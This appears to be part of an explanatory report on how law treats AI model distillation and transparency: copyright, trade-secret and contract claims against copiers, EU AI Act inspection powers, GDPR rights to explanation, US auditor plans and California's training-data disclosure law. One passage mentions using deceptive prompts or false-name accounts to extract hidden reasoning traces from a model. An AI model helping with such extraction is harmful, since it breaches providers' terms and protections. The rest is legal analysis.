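Customers of a commercial language model usually send queries to the provider's computers and hold no copy of the model, so the EU rule about copies probably does not help them. The provider can make every customer accept its terms before it answers any queries. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to reverse engineer their models or to use the answers to build competing ones. A rival who accepts such terms and then trains a student model on the answers has broken a contract. In the EU, that contract might also count as the legal duty that removes the right to study the product.

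Breaking a website's terms is not necessarily a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may use a computer do not "exceed authorized access" merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court held that academics would not violate the federal computer crime law by creating false profiles to test job websites for discrimination, even though the sites' terms banned such profiles. In the US, an honest auditor who breaks a provider's terms is therefore more likely to lose the account or face a civil claim than to be prosecuted. Someone who gets around a technical block, or opens new accounts after a ban, is in a weaker position.

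### Does unauthorised distillation break the law?

Copyright probably gives developers little protection against distillation. In most countries it covers only works with a human author, as a US court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) argues that if nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers, training another model on them does not infringe it. The paper adds that distillation copies behaviour, while copyright does not protect ideas, systems or methods of operation. The argument does not cover human-written text that the model repeats. A hidden system prompt may be protected by copyright, and so may a passage from a novel, though the novelist, not the developer, would normally own the rights to the passage.

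A provider can hardly call an answer a trade secret if it shows the same answer to any paying customer, but taking a large number of answers may still be misappropriation. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a company offered free insurance quotes on its website, and a rival used a bot to collect millions of them. A US appeals court held that taking so many could amount to misappropriating the underlying database, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could make the same argument about the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. The comparison is imperfect, because the bot copied stored data while a distiller collects text that the model generates on request.

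The claim is stronger for reasoning traces, which providers deliberately hide. Using deceptive prompts to extract them, or opening accounts under false names, might also count as misrepresentation. Courts have not settled how these laws apply to distillation, so the table gives only the likely strength of each claim.

| What the copier takes | Copyright | Trade secret | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
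| Ordinary answers | Weak | Weak, perhaps stronger for bulk collection | Strong |
| Hidden reasoning traces | Weak | Plausible, especially after deception | Strong |
| A hidden system prompt | Possible if people wrote it | Plausible | Strong |
| Parameters calculated from answers | Weak | Depends on whether breaking the terms makes the method improper | Strong |

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought its transcripts from data vendors, may never have accepted Anthropic's terms for those conversations. US trade-secret law, however, can apply to a buyer who knew, or should have known, that the seller had obtained a secret improperly. Even a developer that won a contract case would have trouble proving its losses, since nobody outside the rival laboratory can measure how much the copied answers contributed. It might also be unable to collect money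 from a company abroad.

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI treats large-scale distillation as a security threat, but it cannot create an offence or decide whether a model's answer is a trade secret.

### What EU authorities can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, the more sensitive the information, the fewer people receive it, and they receive it in confidence (Margoni and King, 2026, *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*). Authorities can ask the developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, for technical documents. Firms that build on the model get less, and the public gets a summary of the training content. The main powers as of December 2026 were as follows.

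| Provision | Who can use it | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Anyone | Public summary of a general-purpose model's training content | Applies, but models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |
| Article 74 | National authorities | Training data and sometimes source code of high-risk systems | Applies, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
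| Article 75a | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Premises, records and staff of companies whose AI systems it supervises | Applies |
| Article 91 | European Commission | Documents and information about general-purpose models | Applies |
| Article 92 | European Commission and its experts | General-purpose models themselves | Applies |

The loan model would count as high-risk because it judges whether people are creditworthy. The European Commission's current text of *Article 74* gives authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data of such systems, where they need it for their work. They can see source code only if they need it to check that the system meets the Act's requirements and other tests were not enough. This is closer to Google's position on the draft Act than to that of Casper and colleagues. The article does not mention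 weights, although authorities may be able to get them under their general powers.

Authorities can make little use of these powers for now, because the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted in July 2026 and published on the EU's legal website, EUR-Lex, moved them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A lender that starts using its model before the new date will not have to meet the requirements unless it later makes significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities, like Rotterdam's, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

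The same law gave the AI Office stronger powers over chatbots and other systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve data. An order to preserve data would help in a dispute like the newspapers' case against OpenAI.

For general-purpose models, the Commission can start with a request for documents under *Article 91*. If these are not enough to check compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, spells out what this access may include:

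- the weights and the source code
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- any access that the provider gives its own employees

Technical limits must not seriously hinder the evaluation, so a provider could not, for example, block the Commission's experts because their repetitive queries resembled distillation. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off any logging of its queries. This would help keep test questions secret without the sealed machine described earlier, but the provider would have to trust the experts with its weights.

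### What inspectors may keep and reveal

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, except in cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check the expert's security arrangements and any ties to the provider. The expert's duty of secrecy continues after the work ends, but the implementing regulation does not stop the expert from later working for a rival. It would be hard to prove that the expert had used something remembered from an inspection.

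Companies cannot keep a document out of a case by marking it confidential. When the Commission is considering a fine, it can make a company justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it removed. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a chance to object. These rules partly address the concern in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) that companies could avoid the Act's transparency duties by claiming even a system's basic functions as trade secrets.

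The public receives much less. Article 53 requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, based on the AI Office's template. The template covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers must list the websites that supplied the most data. Recital 107, part of the Act's introduction, says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and suggests naming the main data collections. If a summary named Books3, novelists could learn that their books might be in the training data more quickly than by extracting passages from the model, but the summary would not have to list each book.

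*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by January 12, 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared. The AI Office could not enforce the duty to publish summaries until August 2026, so this count does not show how companies have behaved since then.

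### What a refused applicant is owed

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Court of Justice set out what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. It told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

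An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the formula and the value it gave her for each factor. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores the same formula produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice defined the right differently, holding that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. A company cannot refuse to explain its system because it is too complicated. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used, and the Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment*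 (2025), says people must also be able to understand how the system used their data.

After this ruling, the lender that marked down northerners could no longer explain a refusal by income alone. It would have to disclose that it had used the applicant's address. But the Court suggested a counterfactual explanation, which also makes a simple model easier to copy.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court held that a country cannot decide the matter in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying people access if it would reveal a trade secret. An authority or court could therefore compare the explanation with the formula, even if the applicant never saw the formula.

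The GDPR also lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work, and it binds their staff to secrecy. These authorities could therefore investigate how the lender's model uses personal data without waiting for the AI Act's high-risk rules.

### Inspectors in the United States

US plans for outside inspectors of frontier AI still rest on voluntary promises and proposed laws. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start work before they exist. Because each company hires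 its own auditor, the contract between them will probably determine what the auditor can see and publish. When METR worked at Anthropic, for example, Anthropic could redact METR's findings.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Evaluators who worked there every day, but not for the company, could follow up clues that a sealed test would miss. They would also learn much that rivals would like to know, so the law would need strict secrecy rules. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would not override stronger state laws.

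### California's disclosure law

California's law AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, according to a court ruling quoted in Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information.

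Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said the company's datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, the company brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and the Fifth bars it from taking property without compensation.

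In March a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. California's justice department called the decision a "key win", according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). But the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed, not that the law was constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker explains in *When Courts Become the Regulator*. xAI asked a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to overturn the decision, which it called "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The appeal was still pending in July, when CAIDP, a policy group, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected a ruling later in the year and that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply with the law.

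Developers justify secrecy by arguing that choosing, buying and filtering data costs money, and that a rival could copy the results for nothing. Once a company publishes a secret, it cannot make it secret again. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own trade secrets. This objection only partly answers the developers' argument, because a collection can be secret even if each item in it is public. The EU's definition of a trade secret, for example, covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of known components.

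The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California in the appeal. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that large companies control what people can learn about systems that increasingly shape what they read, and that people need this information to make decisions as consumers and citizens. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, one of its lawyers says that the companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know".

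A high-level summary would not let a rival rebuild a model, since even the complete training recipe may not be enough. But a rival could benefit from learning about an unusual data source or a good way of filtering data, so xAI's argument is stronger against disclosing such details than against describing its data in general terms. Confidential inspection would protect the details better than publication, but it would not give the public the information the Knight Institute wants people to have.
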